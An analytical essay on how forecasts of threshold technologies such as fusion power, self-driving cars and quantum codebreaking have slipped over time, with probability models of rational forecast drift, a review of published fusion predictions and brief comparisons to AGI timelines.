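# What past forecasts of fusion, self-driving cars and quantum computing teach about threshold technologies

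## What threshold technologies are and how a forecast can move

Technology forecasting tries to predict when a machine or method will reach some level of performance, cost or use. Forecasters have been both far too optimistic and far too pessimistic. The standard joke about forecasts that never come true is that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. Fusion power would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, traces a printed version of the joke to 1990, when the physicist Robert L. Park told BusinessWeek that people had been saying it.

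Solar power has roughly the opposite history. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes a yearly energy outlook, and for years its main scenario showed annual installations of solar panels staying about level. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised the starting point each year to match actual installations but kept the line after it flat. The editions of 2002 to 2010 put solar additions in 2015 at 1 to 5 gigawatts, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Greenpeace's news outlet, Unearthed. The world installed about 50. The agency says its scenarios follow current policy and are not predictions. That defence is partly fair, but commercial analysts made the same mistake and cannot use it. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120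 to 125 gigawatts through 2024. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* notes that, during the pandemic in 2020, the industry installed about 135.

One possible explanation is that fusion and solar power are different kinds of technology. A threshold technology delivers little of its intended value until its performance passes some level, and nobody knows how much effort that will take. Fusion power, self-driving cars and quantum computers are examples. A learning curve is a regular fall in cost, or rise in performance, with time or cumulative production. Solar panels, batteries and computer chips have each followed one.

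The difference is one of degree. Solar power had a threshold too, since a panel that costs more than grid electricity sells only where there is no grid. But there were such places, and satellites before them, so every fall in cost brought a few more buyers. Threshold technologies, in turn, often improve smoothly before they reach the threshold. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 as a "march of nines", in which taking a car from 90% reliable to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so does each further nine. Patel's rough figure for human drivers is one mistake every 400,000 miles. (He did not say what counts as a mistake, so the number is good for an order of magnitude at best.) A car that makes one mistake every 1,000 miles drives 99.9% of its miles without one, which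 is three nines; matching the human figure takes about 5.6. If each nine takes the same work, the car's makers have done more than half of it and can sell driver assistance, but they still cannot sell the driverless car they set out to sell.

### What each technology has to pass

Fusion has at least two levels to reach. Physicists measure an experiment by its gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that lasers or heaters deliver. A gain above 1 is scientific breakeven. The National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory, passed it in December 2022 and reached 4.13 in April 2025 (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). A power plant needs a higher gain because it loses energy both in heating the fuel and in turning fusion heat into electricity. Suppose the heating system delivers a tenth of the electricity it draws, and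 the turbines turn 40% of the fusion heat back into electricity. The gain then has to exceed 1/(0.1 × 0.4), or 25, for the plant to generate more electricity than its heating system uses. The plant also has to sell its power at a price buyers will accept.

A self-driving car has to drive at least as safely as people do, with no person in it ready to take over. An empty car that calls a remote operator every few miles still depends on a human driver. This is presumably why the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, names the rate of human intervention as the key measure.

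Quantum computers need more explaining. They compute with qubits, physical systems that can hold a combination of 0 and 1 and lose it very easily. Error correction spreads one dependable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The additional qubits bring errors of their own, so the scheme helps only when the physical error rate is below a critical value, about 1% for the codes in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (2026). Above that, encoding does harm. An approximate relation, which Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, use for the most studied family of codes, shows how sharp the turn is:

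ε ∝ (p / p_thr)^((d+1)/2)

Here ε is the logical error rate, p the physical error rate, p_thr the critical value, and d the code's "distance", which sets its size at 2d² − 1 physical qubits. If the critical value is 1% and the physical error rate is 4%, each increase of two in the distance makes the logical error rate about four times worse. If engineers halve the physical error rate to 2%, each such increase still doubles the logical error rate. At 0.5%, the same increase halves it.

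The Google team was the first to show this turn clearly on a real processor. Its distance-7 code used 101 qubits, and each increase of two in distance cut errors by a factor of 2.14. The logical qubit still failed about once in 700 cycles, while many applications need fewer than one error in ten billion operations. If the factor of 2.14 held at larger distances, a logical qubit that failed once in ten billion cycles would need a distance of about 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits. The team also saw bursts of errors about once an hour and did not know the cause.

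The further threshold that worries governments is a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, meaning one able to break the public-key encryption in common use. The usual test is factoring RSA-2048, a 2048-bit number of the kind that protects RSA encryption. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimate that this requires billions of consecutive error-free operations, while a machine with no error correction can manage thousands.

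### What a forecaster does not know

Forecasters of a threshold technology have to guess where the threshold lies, how fast work is approaching it, and whether crossing it will give a usable product. They tend to combine these separate guesses into a single date.

Breaking RSA-2048 is the clearest case of a threshold whose location is uncertain. In 2019 Craig Gidney and a co-author estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under one million with the same assumptions about the hardware. Better algorithms and error correction had moved the threshold closer without any improvement in the qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) lowers the estimate further, to roughly 67,000 to 102,000 qubits, and a 2026 design by Pappalardo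 and colleagues needs 22,593.

These last two numbers are for different kinds of machine, so the four numbers don't form a single downward trend. The 22,593-qubit design assumes qubits that go about a hundred years without one type of error, far longer than anyone has yet measured. If they go only an hour without it, the estimate doubles to about 45,000 qubits. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argue in a related case, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, that a larger machine with modest requirements may well be easier to build than a smaller one with severe requirements.

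How quickly a technology approaches its threshold depends on people's decisions as much as on physics. US spending on fusion averaged $1 billion a year from 1975 to 1982, then fell quickly, and ran at $300 to $400 million a year between 2000 and 2012, according to *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021). A 1976 US development plan had classed funding at that level as too low to ever produce a result. A physicist who said "twenty years" in 1976 may have meant twenty years at the plan's budget. We can't tell whether that forecast would have been right, because the plan's faster tracks were never funded. But a technology can arrive later than forecast because the forecaster misjudged either its funding or its difficulty.

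A product can arrive long after a successful demonstration. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, and it drove perfectly. Karpathy thought the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time." Quantum codebreaking could also lose some of its use before the machine arrives. Babbush and colleagues, like Pappalardo and colleagues, urge everyone to move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and the more people do, the less there will be left to break.

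### Years remaining and predicted date

Suppose a physicist says in 2000 that fusion power is 20 years away, and says the same in 2010. The years remaining have not changed, but the predicted date, which is the year of the forecast plus the years remaining, has moved from 2020 to 2030. A physicist who still expected fusion power in 2020 would have said "ten years" in 2010. Forecasters usually give the years remaining, but the predicted date is more useful to track because it shows the delay when the years remaining stay the same.

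A forecast is stable if its predicted date hardly changes between updates. It drifts if that date moves gradually in one direction, earlier or later, over many updates. It jumps if either the date or the probability the forecaster puts on arrival changes by a large amount within about a year.

*Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) plots predicted dates for fusion against the years in which people made the predictions. A predicted date arrives only if the forecaster's line meets the diagonal, where the predicted date is the current year. If the forecast never changes, the line is flat and meets the diagonal on schedule. In the fusion joke, the date slips by a year every year, so the line runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it. If the date slips more slowly, the technology arrives late; a forecast that starts at 20 years and slips by six months each year comes due after 40 years. The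 date can also slip faster than in the joke. In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Peter Turchi (2022) recalls that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30. If the programmes started in 1950, those forecasts point to 1970, 1990 and 2010, a slip of two years for every year that passed. However, Turchi was remembering sixty years of briefings, not counting published forecasts.

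Two cautions apply to any such graph. The points usually come from different people, so the forecast dates may trend later even if no individual changed their mind, because new optimists replaced those of the previous decade. Telling a gradual shift from a sudden one also requires closely spaced readings. In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do) 50 years away, in about 2070. By February 2026, the median was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Those two readings do not show whether the date moved gradually or suddenly. In the most recent year of that series, the median instead moved two years later while only one year passed, so the time remaining rose from about six years to seven.

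### What counts as arrival

None of this works unless the forecaster fixes in advance what "arrival" means. Three stages recur, and decades can separate them.

| | Laboratory proof | First service | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | An experiment gives a gain above 1 | A plant sells electricity to a grid | Fusion supplies a noticeable share of electricity |
| Self-driving cars | A car completes a route on public roads without help | Paying passengers ride with no driver in the car | Most people can get such a ride where they live |
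| Quantum computers | A larger error-correcting code makes fewer errors | A machine factors an RSA-2048 number | Many organisations can run such machines |

Many arguments over old forecasts are about which event the forecaster meant. In February 1968, the Science News headline "Power within 30 years" gave a single number for a forecast by David J. Rose that covered two events. In the excerpt reprinted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years, or by about 1973, and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or about 1993 to 2003.

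Even laboratory proof can have two dates, depending on how it is defined. The National Ignition Facility achieved ignition in August 2021 if the word means that the fuel's own heat began to spread the burn. It did so in December 2022 if ignition means more fusion energy out than laser energy in, which is the US National Academies' definition. Both definitions are reasonable, and the outcome of a bet on ignition by the end of 2021 would have depended on which one was used. Self-driving cars raise the same problem at the other end of the table. When Patel asked why the technology had taken a decade to go from demonstrations to thousands of cars driving themselves, Karpathy objected that it was "not even near done". They agreed on the facts about the cars but disagreed about which stage the technology had reached.

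For AI, the gap between stages can exceed a working lifetime. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. The 69-year gap still seems long for deployment alone, and the paper also notes that the wording of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

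### Why forecasters of transformative AI argue over these cases

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced this definition. AI that sped up science enough would qualify, even if it didn't match people at everything.

Forecasters have no record of such a technology arriving, so they borrow records from other technologies, and their conclusions depend heavily on which ones they choose. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) calls self-driving "child's play" beside AGI and lists the missed predictions. It argues that if companies with every incentive to predict the easier problem correctly were off by years, forecasts for the harder one should be heavily discounted. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*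 (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee compared the AI industry's mood in January 2025 to the self-driving industry's in 2018, when Waymo was arranging to buy up to 62,000 minivans.

*AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses fusion for the same purpose. It argues that physicists know the laws that govern a fusion reactor and one is still at least 15 years off, so AGI, which has no comparable theory, should come no sooner. One commenter replied that fusion experts keep finding the work harder than they expected, whereas AI experts keep finding it easier. The author answered that people have been overoptimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage, but neither of them supported their claim with a count of past forecasts.

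Writing on AI, in turn, borrows from the history of nuclear energy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. This is an anecdote picked because it is striking, and in a sense the fusion joke is too.

People also disagree about whether transformative AI has a threshold at all. Users already pay for AI systems that fall well short of it, which makes AI look more like solar panels than like fusion. Karpathy expects AI to keep spreading gradually and economic growth to stay near its usual 2% a year. Patel thinks a machine that could fully replace a human worker would be different in kind, because it would add labour to the economy, and that growth could then reach 20%.

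## Theory: how forecasts should move when the arrival date is unknown

A forecaster can reason perfectly about a threshold technology and still have to move the predicted date later every year. How fast the date should move depends on how the forecaster spreads the probability of arrival over future years. Seismologists face a similar problem in predicting earthquakes. Sornette and Knopoff show in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* that after a long quiet spell on a fault, the next earthquake can be either nearer or further off, depending on the pattern of intervals between earthquakes.

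Suppose the only news each year is that the technology has not arrived. The forecaster crosses out the year that has just ended and scales up the probabilities of the later years so that they add up to 1 again. This changes the expected years remaining in two ways. One year has passed, which takes one off. But the year that the forecaster crossed out was the earliest on the list, so the average of the years still on it is later. For the mean wait, the two effects combine into a simple rule:

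slope of years remaining = (hazard rate × mean years remaining) − 1

The hazard rate is the chance that the technology arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. A slope of −1 means the years remaining fall by one each year, so the predicted date does not change. The product in brackets is how many years the predicted date slips for each year that passes. Sornette and Knopoff give this formula for the moment just after an earthquake, and the same algebra works at any later time.

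### Four models of the wait

The simplest case is a known date, such as the date of an eclipse. The hazard rate is zero until then, so the slope is −1 and the predicted date never moves.

Now suppose the hazard rate is 1/30 in every year. The mean wait is 30 years, the product is 1 and the slope is 0. A forecaster who says "30 years" at the start and again ten years later is right both times, so "always 30 years away" can be a correct forecast. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, calls such a process memoryless and gives the example of a radioactive particle, which is no closer to decaying after a long wait than after a short one. The median wait is 30 × ln 2, or 20.8 years, which is shorter than the mean because a few very long waits pull the mean up. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore say "30 years" and "21 years", and both could repeat their forecasts for as long as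 the technology has not arrived. The chance that they are still waiting is 37% after 30 years and 14% after 60.

A constant hazard suits a technology that depends on one lucky idea better than one that needs a long programme of work. In 1968 David Rose estimated that fusion would reach the grid 20 to 30 years after the start of full-scale development. Suppose that start had a constant hazard with a mean wait of ten years, and the work after it took exactly 25 years. A good forecaster would then say "35 years" every year until development began, and count down from 25 after that.

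The third model deals with effort instead of luck. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers problems that yield nothing until total spending reaches some amount D and yield completely at that point. An economical fusion reactor is one of the examples. Someone who doesn't know D even to an order of magnitude can treat each doubling of total effort as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If D lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

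log(z/x) / log(y/x)

When total effort grows exponentially, doublings come at regular intervals, so equal chances per doubling become equal chances per year. If total effort doubles every six years (growth of about 12% a year) and the problem could need up to about a thousand times the effort so far, or roughly ten doublings, then arrival is equally likely in each of the next 60 years. The expected date is year 30. If nothing has arrived by year 20, the expected date moves to year 40, the midpoint of the years left. If nothing has arrived by year 40, it moves to year 50. The expected wait falls from 30 years to 20 to 10, which is half a year for each year that passes, a slope of −0.5.

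This slope depends on how fast effort grows as well as on beliefs about difficulty. If annual spending stays constant, doubling the total effort made by year 20 takes another 20 years, the next doubling takes 40, and the one after that takes 80. In that case, the median number of years remaining rises until total effort reaches a quarter of the most the problem could need. US spending on fusion fell after 1982, so an American forecaster using this model had good reason to let the date slip by more than half a year per year.

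The fourth model is a power law in which the median time remaining equals the time already spent. After 20 years of work the forecaster predicts 20 more, and after 40 years predicts 40 more, so the slope is +1. The total wait has a one-in-three chance of being at least three times as long as the wait so far, and a one-in-four chance of being at least four times as long. These chances fall so slowly that the mean wait is infinite, so only the median is useful. Peter Turchi recalls that the years remaining in fusion forecasts always matched the age of the programmes, which fits this pattern exactly.

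Ord shows that a competent forecaster can produce such a series. The derivation assumes only that the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and that the forecaster starts out thinking every rate from zero up to some maximum equally likely. Each year without an arrival is evidence against the high rates, so the forecaster's estimate of the rate keeps falling. In the long run, the median remaining wait approaches the time already spent, even though the technology has not become any harder. A weaker version of the effect remains if the hazard is rising. If it rises in proportion to time, and the forecaster is equally unsure how steeply, the median remaining wait settles at about 41% of the time already spent, so it still grows. The effect fades if the forecaster can rule out rates close to zero, and it disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age.

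Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a power law of this kind for AGI. According to *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the two were forecasting when people would know how much work was left, which could be well before AGI arrived. Cotton-Barratt has two reservations about the power law. It implies a real chance of success at any minute, although researchers can often see that they are nowhere near. It also implies that the problem certainly has a solution.

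### Why a technology still awaited has a slipping date

If 60 technologies follow the third model and one arrives in each of the next 60 years, in an order nobody knows, forecasters will at first say "year 30" for all of them. Forty of them will have arrived by year 40, in about year 20 on average, which is ten years ahead of the forecast. Forecasters will then say "year 50" for each of the remaining 20, which is two decades later than they first said. The original forecast was right on average across all 60 technologies, but anyone who looks in year 40 only at those that have not arrived will find that every date has slipped.

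Under both the constant hazard and the power law, the predicted date slips for as long as the technology has not arrived and the hazard rate is above zero. The date stays fixed only if it is known in advance. A slipping date therefore does not show that the forecasters were biased, and the joke about a technology that is always 30 years away was bound to be about one that was late.

Drift counts against a forecaster who claimed to know the date, and it can also count against one who gave odds. Someone who put the chance of arrival at 1 in 30 each year should expect 60 years without arrival about 14% of the time, so bad luck could explain such a run. For someone who said 1 in 10, the figure is about 0.25%, which is too low for bad luck to be a good explanation.

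A long delay slightly raises the chance that the technology is impossible. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) describe a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. The chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. Meanwhile, the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. Falk and colleagues point out that waiting works the same way as searching, and give the example of a late-night bus that may have stopped running.

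If decades replace the drawers, this is the third model with some chance that the technology never arrives. When half the window has passed without success, the chance of eventual success has fallen by only 13 percentage points, while the chance of success in the coming decade has risen. A forecaster who gives some probability to the technology never arriving has no expected date, because the average would include an infinite wait. A published date presumably assumes that the technology will arrive.

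### Probabilities for a fixed date

The probability of arrival by a fixed year, such as 2040, is a better place to look for mistakes than the predicted date, because honest forecasts of the date can slip at almost any speed. Changes in this probability should be unpredictable. If a forecaster who says 30% today already expects to say 40% next year, they have reason to say 40% now. Mathematicians call a sequence in which the best guess of the next value is the present value a martingale. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, credit Nordhaus with the result for single-number forecasts and extend it to forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. According to *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021), such probabilities should also vary by a known amount, so too much or too little variation indicates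 a flaw.

A forecast can fall steadily for years even when its changes are unpredictable. With a hazard rate of 1/30 per year, the chance of arrival within the first 30 years starts at 63%. If nothing arrives, it is 39% after 15 years and 3% with a year to go. To anyone who looks only at that path, the forecaster will seem to be steadily backing down. But in each of those years there was also a small chance that the technology would arrive and the probability would jump to 100%, and on average that possible jump exactly offsets the decline.

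Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this balance into a test. They measure the movement of a series of probabilities as the sum of its squared changes, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. Uncertainty is therefore greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a single change from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster knows the first factor in advance, and the second averages zero because the sequence is a martingale, so the product also averages zero.

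One of their examples is the chance that two coin tosses both give heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, and the movement is 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. The same holds for any question that eventually gets an answer. A forecaster who starts at 30% should expect total movement of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, whether the news comes all at once or in many small pieces.

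Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, so some of this might be carelessness. But those whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second, which looks like a personal habit. Random reporting errors could explain the excess only if someone who believed 50% typically reported a number about 13 percentage points off, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, for more than 286,000 sports events, moved only 4.6% too much, or 1.2% excluding the smallest trades. Estimates from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little.

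The test has serious limits for technology forecasts. It detects overreaction well but often misses steady optimism. In simulations, forecasters who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, but then reasoned correctly, failed it about 5% of the time, the same rate as perfect forecasters. The test is also weak evidence about any one technology. Under the bound Augenblick and Rabin prove, a single series of forecasts that starts at 30% must reach a total movement of about 2.5 to fail at the usual 5% level. A swing from 30% to 50% and back adds 0.08, so failing would take about 31 such swings.

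Selection is a problem here too. In the example with a 63% chance of arrival within 30 years, expected movement is 0.23, but if the forecaster updates once a year and the technology fails to arrive, actual movement is only about 0.014. Most of the expected movement comes from cases in which the technology arrives, so someone who tested only overdue technologies would wrongly conclude that their forecasters had been far too sluggish.

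The test does not work for the many forecasts that give a date but no probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however wild, could be the likely result of rational updating in some situation, because a tiny chance of an extreme outcome can offset any swing. To make the series testable, the forecaster would also have to state how widely the possible dates are spread.

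### Why rolling-horizon probabilities are different

Surveys often ask for the chance of arrival within the next ten years. In 2025 that means by 2035, and in 2030 it means by 2040. The two answers are about different events, so the second need not equal the first on average, even if the forecaster is perfect. Wilkinson and Ferro distinguish such sequences from those in which every forecast is about the same event, and derive the martingale property only for the second kind.

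The table gives the answers of four forecasters who have learned only that the technology hasn't arrived. "Year 20" and "year 40" mean years since work began, and for the power law, the slip refers to the median date.

| Model | Predicted date slips each year by | Chance within ten years, asked in year 20 | Chance within ten years, asked in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known date (year 60) | 0 years | 0% | 0% |
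| Constant hazard of 1/30 | 1 year | 28% | 28% |
| Even chance over 60 years | 0.5 years | 25% | 50% |
| Power law | 2 years | 33% | 20% |

The third row is the easiest to misread as growing optimism. The forecast rises from 25% to 50% over 20 years, but the expected date also moves later, from year 40 to year 50. Augenblick and Rabin's test would count the predictable rise as a response to news. The forecaster in the second row would pass only because their answer never changes, which leaves no movement to measure.

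A survey that asks about several horizons partly avoids the problem. The 15-year answer in 2025 and the 10-year answer in 2030 are both about 2040, so they form a fixed-date series if the same people answer and the definition of arrival stays the same.

### Jumps, and how to tell the models apart

In all four models, the forecast moves smoothly until the technology arrives. If the date is known, the arrival is no surprise. Under a constant hazard of 1/30 per year, the technology always arrives 30 years before the expected date, however long the wait has been. Under the 60-year window, this gap shrinks from 30 years at the start to 10 years by year 40. Under the power law, the gap grows with the wait, and a technology that arrives in year 40 is 40 years ahead of the median forecast.

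A jump before arrival therefore needs another cause, most obviously news about the threshold. Craig Gidney's 2025 estimate cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 by a factor of at least 20. If the number of qubits in the best machines doubled every two years and were the only obstacle, the new estimate would have brought the date nearly nine years closer at once. Likewise, in the third model, a forecaster who learns that the problem needs at most 30 times the effort so far, rather than at most 1,000 times, shortens the window from 60 years to 30 and moves the expected date from year 30 to year 15.

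Such jumps are rational, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next one. If fixed-date probabilities jump up repeatedly, with no decline between jumps to offset them, that suggests forecasters are learning too slowly. A jump up followed by a fall back suggests overreaction, which is the more likely fault in individual forecasters, given the 20% excess in Augenblick and Rabin's data.

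The models are hard to tell apart using published forecasts. People have fitted a slope to fusion forecasts, but such a fit mixes forecasters who mean different things by a date, and a slope near zero could come from a constant hazard or from the third model with slow growth in effort. How forecasts respond to a change in funding is more informative. If spending collapses, a forecaster who thinks progress depends on total effort should add years to the wait, while one who believes in a fixed chance per calendar year should add none.

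Measured progress also helps if forecasters know where the threshold is. As fusion gain or a qubit's error rate gets close to the required level, they have much more evidence than the absence of success, and the slope should steepen towards −1. If it doesn't, perhaps the forecasters are ignoring the measurements, or the real obstacle is something nobody is measuring.

The power law is the hardest to confirm or rule out. Sornette and Knopoff show that if a power law has a cutoff, meaning a longest possible wait, the expected time remaining grows for most of the wait, as it does under an ordinary power law, and then falls as the cutoff approaches. Observers who have seen only waits well short of a cutoff cannot tell whether one exists. Ord notes that a falling hazard rate produces the same record as a constant one that the forecaster is still learning about, and that only repeated trials or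 a close look inside the process could separate them. Nobody can rerun the history of fusion, so the nearest substitute for repeated trials is a set of comparable technologies whose waits have ended, chosen without regard to whether they came early or late.

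## Published predictions about fusion power since the 1950s

The record of published dates for fusion begins in August 1955, when the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva. Bhabha, the conference president, predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reprinted the passage in an anniversary booklet (IAEA 2008). Read literally, the prediction is only of a method, which might mean no more than a laboratory experiment. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported it as a prediction of useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought even this was conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that fusion was a long-range project.

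Bhabha kept to his original date. According to a story in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, someone at the next Geneva conference asked him how long the work would take now, and he replied, "Twenty minus two." That date passed half a century ago, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

At that second conference, in September 1958, the British physicist John Cockcroft gave a more careful answer. He agreed with his colleague Peter Thonemann that reaching breakeven might well take ten years, and that it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. He said that the American physicist Edward Teller expected it to take longer still. Cockcroft separated breakeven from economic power, gave only a minimum time for the second and did not promise a power station, but his date for breakeven was still far too early. A laser laboratory passed scientific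 breakeven in 2022, 54 years after the 1968 date he had suggested, and the magnetic machines he was discussing have yet to do so.

In 1968 David Rose forecast that fusion would reach the grid between about 1993 and 2003. The early forecasts do not fit well with Peter Turchi's recollection that the reactor was always as many years away as the research programmes were old. The US programme began in 1951. It was four years old when Bhabha said 20 years, seven when Cockcroft said at least 20, and 17 when Rose said 25 to 35. When it was 29, Congress set a target 20 years away. The time remaining varied between 20 and 35 years, which is closer to the old joke than to Turchi's version of it. Turchi may well have heard different forecasts in unpublished briefings.

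Turchi also mentions that engineers used to make the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, that it was thirty years away and always would be, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it. Turchi attributes this success partly to frequent, quick tests, which fusion researchers may be unable to copy because their machines are so large and expensive.

### Forty-five texts from 1986 to 2022

Showing a trend takes more than a handful of famous quotations, and the best attempt at a larger sample is Takeda, Keeley and Managi's *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023). They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for texts on fusion that contained phrases such as "years away" or words such as "breakthrough", then followed up references in those texts. They preferred journal articles but also took technical reports, government documents and editorials, for a total of 45 texts. From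 each text they recorded the predicted number of years, using the midpoint of any range, and whether the prediction was for the first plant to feed a grid (a "demonstration" plant) or the first commercial one. Some texts covered both, so the sample has 23 predictions for demonstration plants and 26 for commercial ones.

In the paper's first fits, which were straight lines, the predicted years remaining fell by 0.25 per year for demonstration plants and by 0.43 per year for commercial plants. One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the next sentence and the results table both match the order given here, and refitting the listed statements also gives a fall of 0.25 for demonstration plants. If the predicted dates had stayed fixed, the years remaining would have fallen by 1 per year, so the date slipped by about nine months every year for a demonstration plant and about seven for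 a commercial one.

Neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero, the slope implied by the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. Each line accounts for less than 8% of the variation between statements. For demonstration plants, the slope's margin of error is about ±0.4, so the statements are consistent with the joke but not with a predicted date that stayed fixed.

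Takeda and colleagues base their main conclusion on curves, which fit better. The curve for demonstration plants is a parabola that peaks in 2006, at 29.2 years away. The one for commercial plants is a cubic that peaks in 2001, at 53.0 years. They summarise the result as four numbers at ten-year steps back from 2023, and declare the joke "proven wrong, technically speaking". The numbers come from the demonstration curve, and converting them into predicted dates gives this:

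| Year of forecast | Years remaining | Predicted date | Slip over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 19 years |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 9.5 years |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | none |

(The four values match the curve at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, which would make each date a year earlier and leave the slips as they are.)

On these figures, forecasters in the 1990s moved their predicted date for fusion back by almost two years for every year that passed, which is faster than the joke implies. In the 2000s they moved it back by about one year per year, and then the date stayed the same for a decade. If that is right, it is the most encouraging fact in the record, because forecasters who learn only that fusion hasn't arrived should normally keep moving the date back. The steady date suggests that people had learned something more, perhaps from experiments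 or new funding. It could also mean that different people were making the forecasts.

The table's 1990s figures rest on very little data, because only one of the 23 demonstration statements dates from before 2000, a remark from 1989 that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". The safest summary of the demonstration data is probably a straight line through the other 22 statements, which has a statistically significant slope of −0.57. On that line, the predicted date moves from about 2032 in 2000 to about 2041 in 2022, a slip of five months a year.

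The parabola's shape is no evidence that the predicted dates stopped slipping after 2013, because a parabola that has started to fall must fall faster and faster. Extended further, the curve reaches zero years remaining in about 2031, a decade before the date it gives for statements made in 2023. Simple averages of the raw statements are better evidence, and they do show the apparent halt. The six demonstration statements from 2000 to 2006 give an average date of 2033, the three from 2010 to 2012 give 2041, and the eleven from 2020 to 2022 give 2040. However, the 2041 average rests on just three dates, which run from 2030 to 2050.

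By a rough count, 11 of the 26 commercial "forecasts" are versions of the joke, including one from a 2011 book whose author mentions it to refute it. Takeda and colleagues defend including them by arguing that a writer who chooses to quote "50 years" and not "30" reveals a mood. They may be partly right, but this is an odd way to measure expert opinion. In their sample, the figure in the joke is 50 years from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 onwards. Leaving out the 11 jokes makes the commercial slope steeper, at about −0.6, but the remaining 15 statements are too few to distinguish it from zero.

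Some of the other entries are also doubtful. One is the planned date of a self-sustaining reaction in an experiment, listed as if it were the date of a power plant. Another is listed as a forecast of eight years, but is based on a remark that most companies expect no grid power until the 2030s "at the earliest". Takeda and colleagues also say that their search was not systematic, so nobody can tell how many texts it missed or whether those were more pessimistic.

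An influx of optimistic company forecasts doesn't fully explain the halt, since leaving out the two recent demonstration entries that report companies' plans moves the 2020–22 average only from 2040 to 2041. Several of the remaining entries are targets set by governments or their advisers, such as Britain's plan for a prototype plant by 2040. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since officials may choose a date because it is politically useful. Takeda, who co-founded the engineering start-up Kyoto Fusioneering, also has a stake in the answer. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* Takeda worries that, contrary to the joke, people expect fusion too soon: in a poll of 4,000 people in Japan, the most common answer to when fusion would first generate electricity was within ten years.

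### The defence that the money never came

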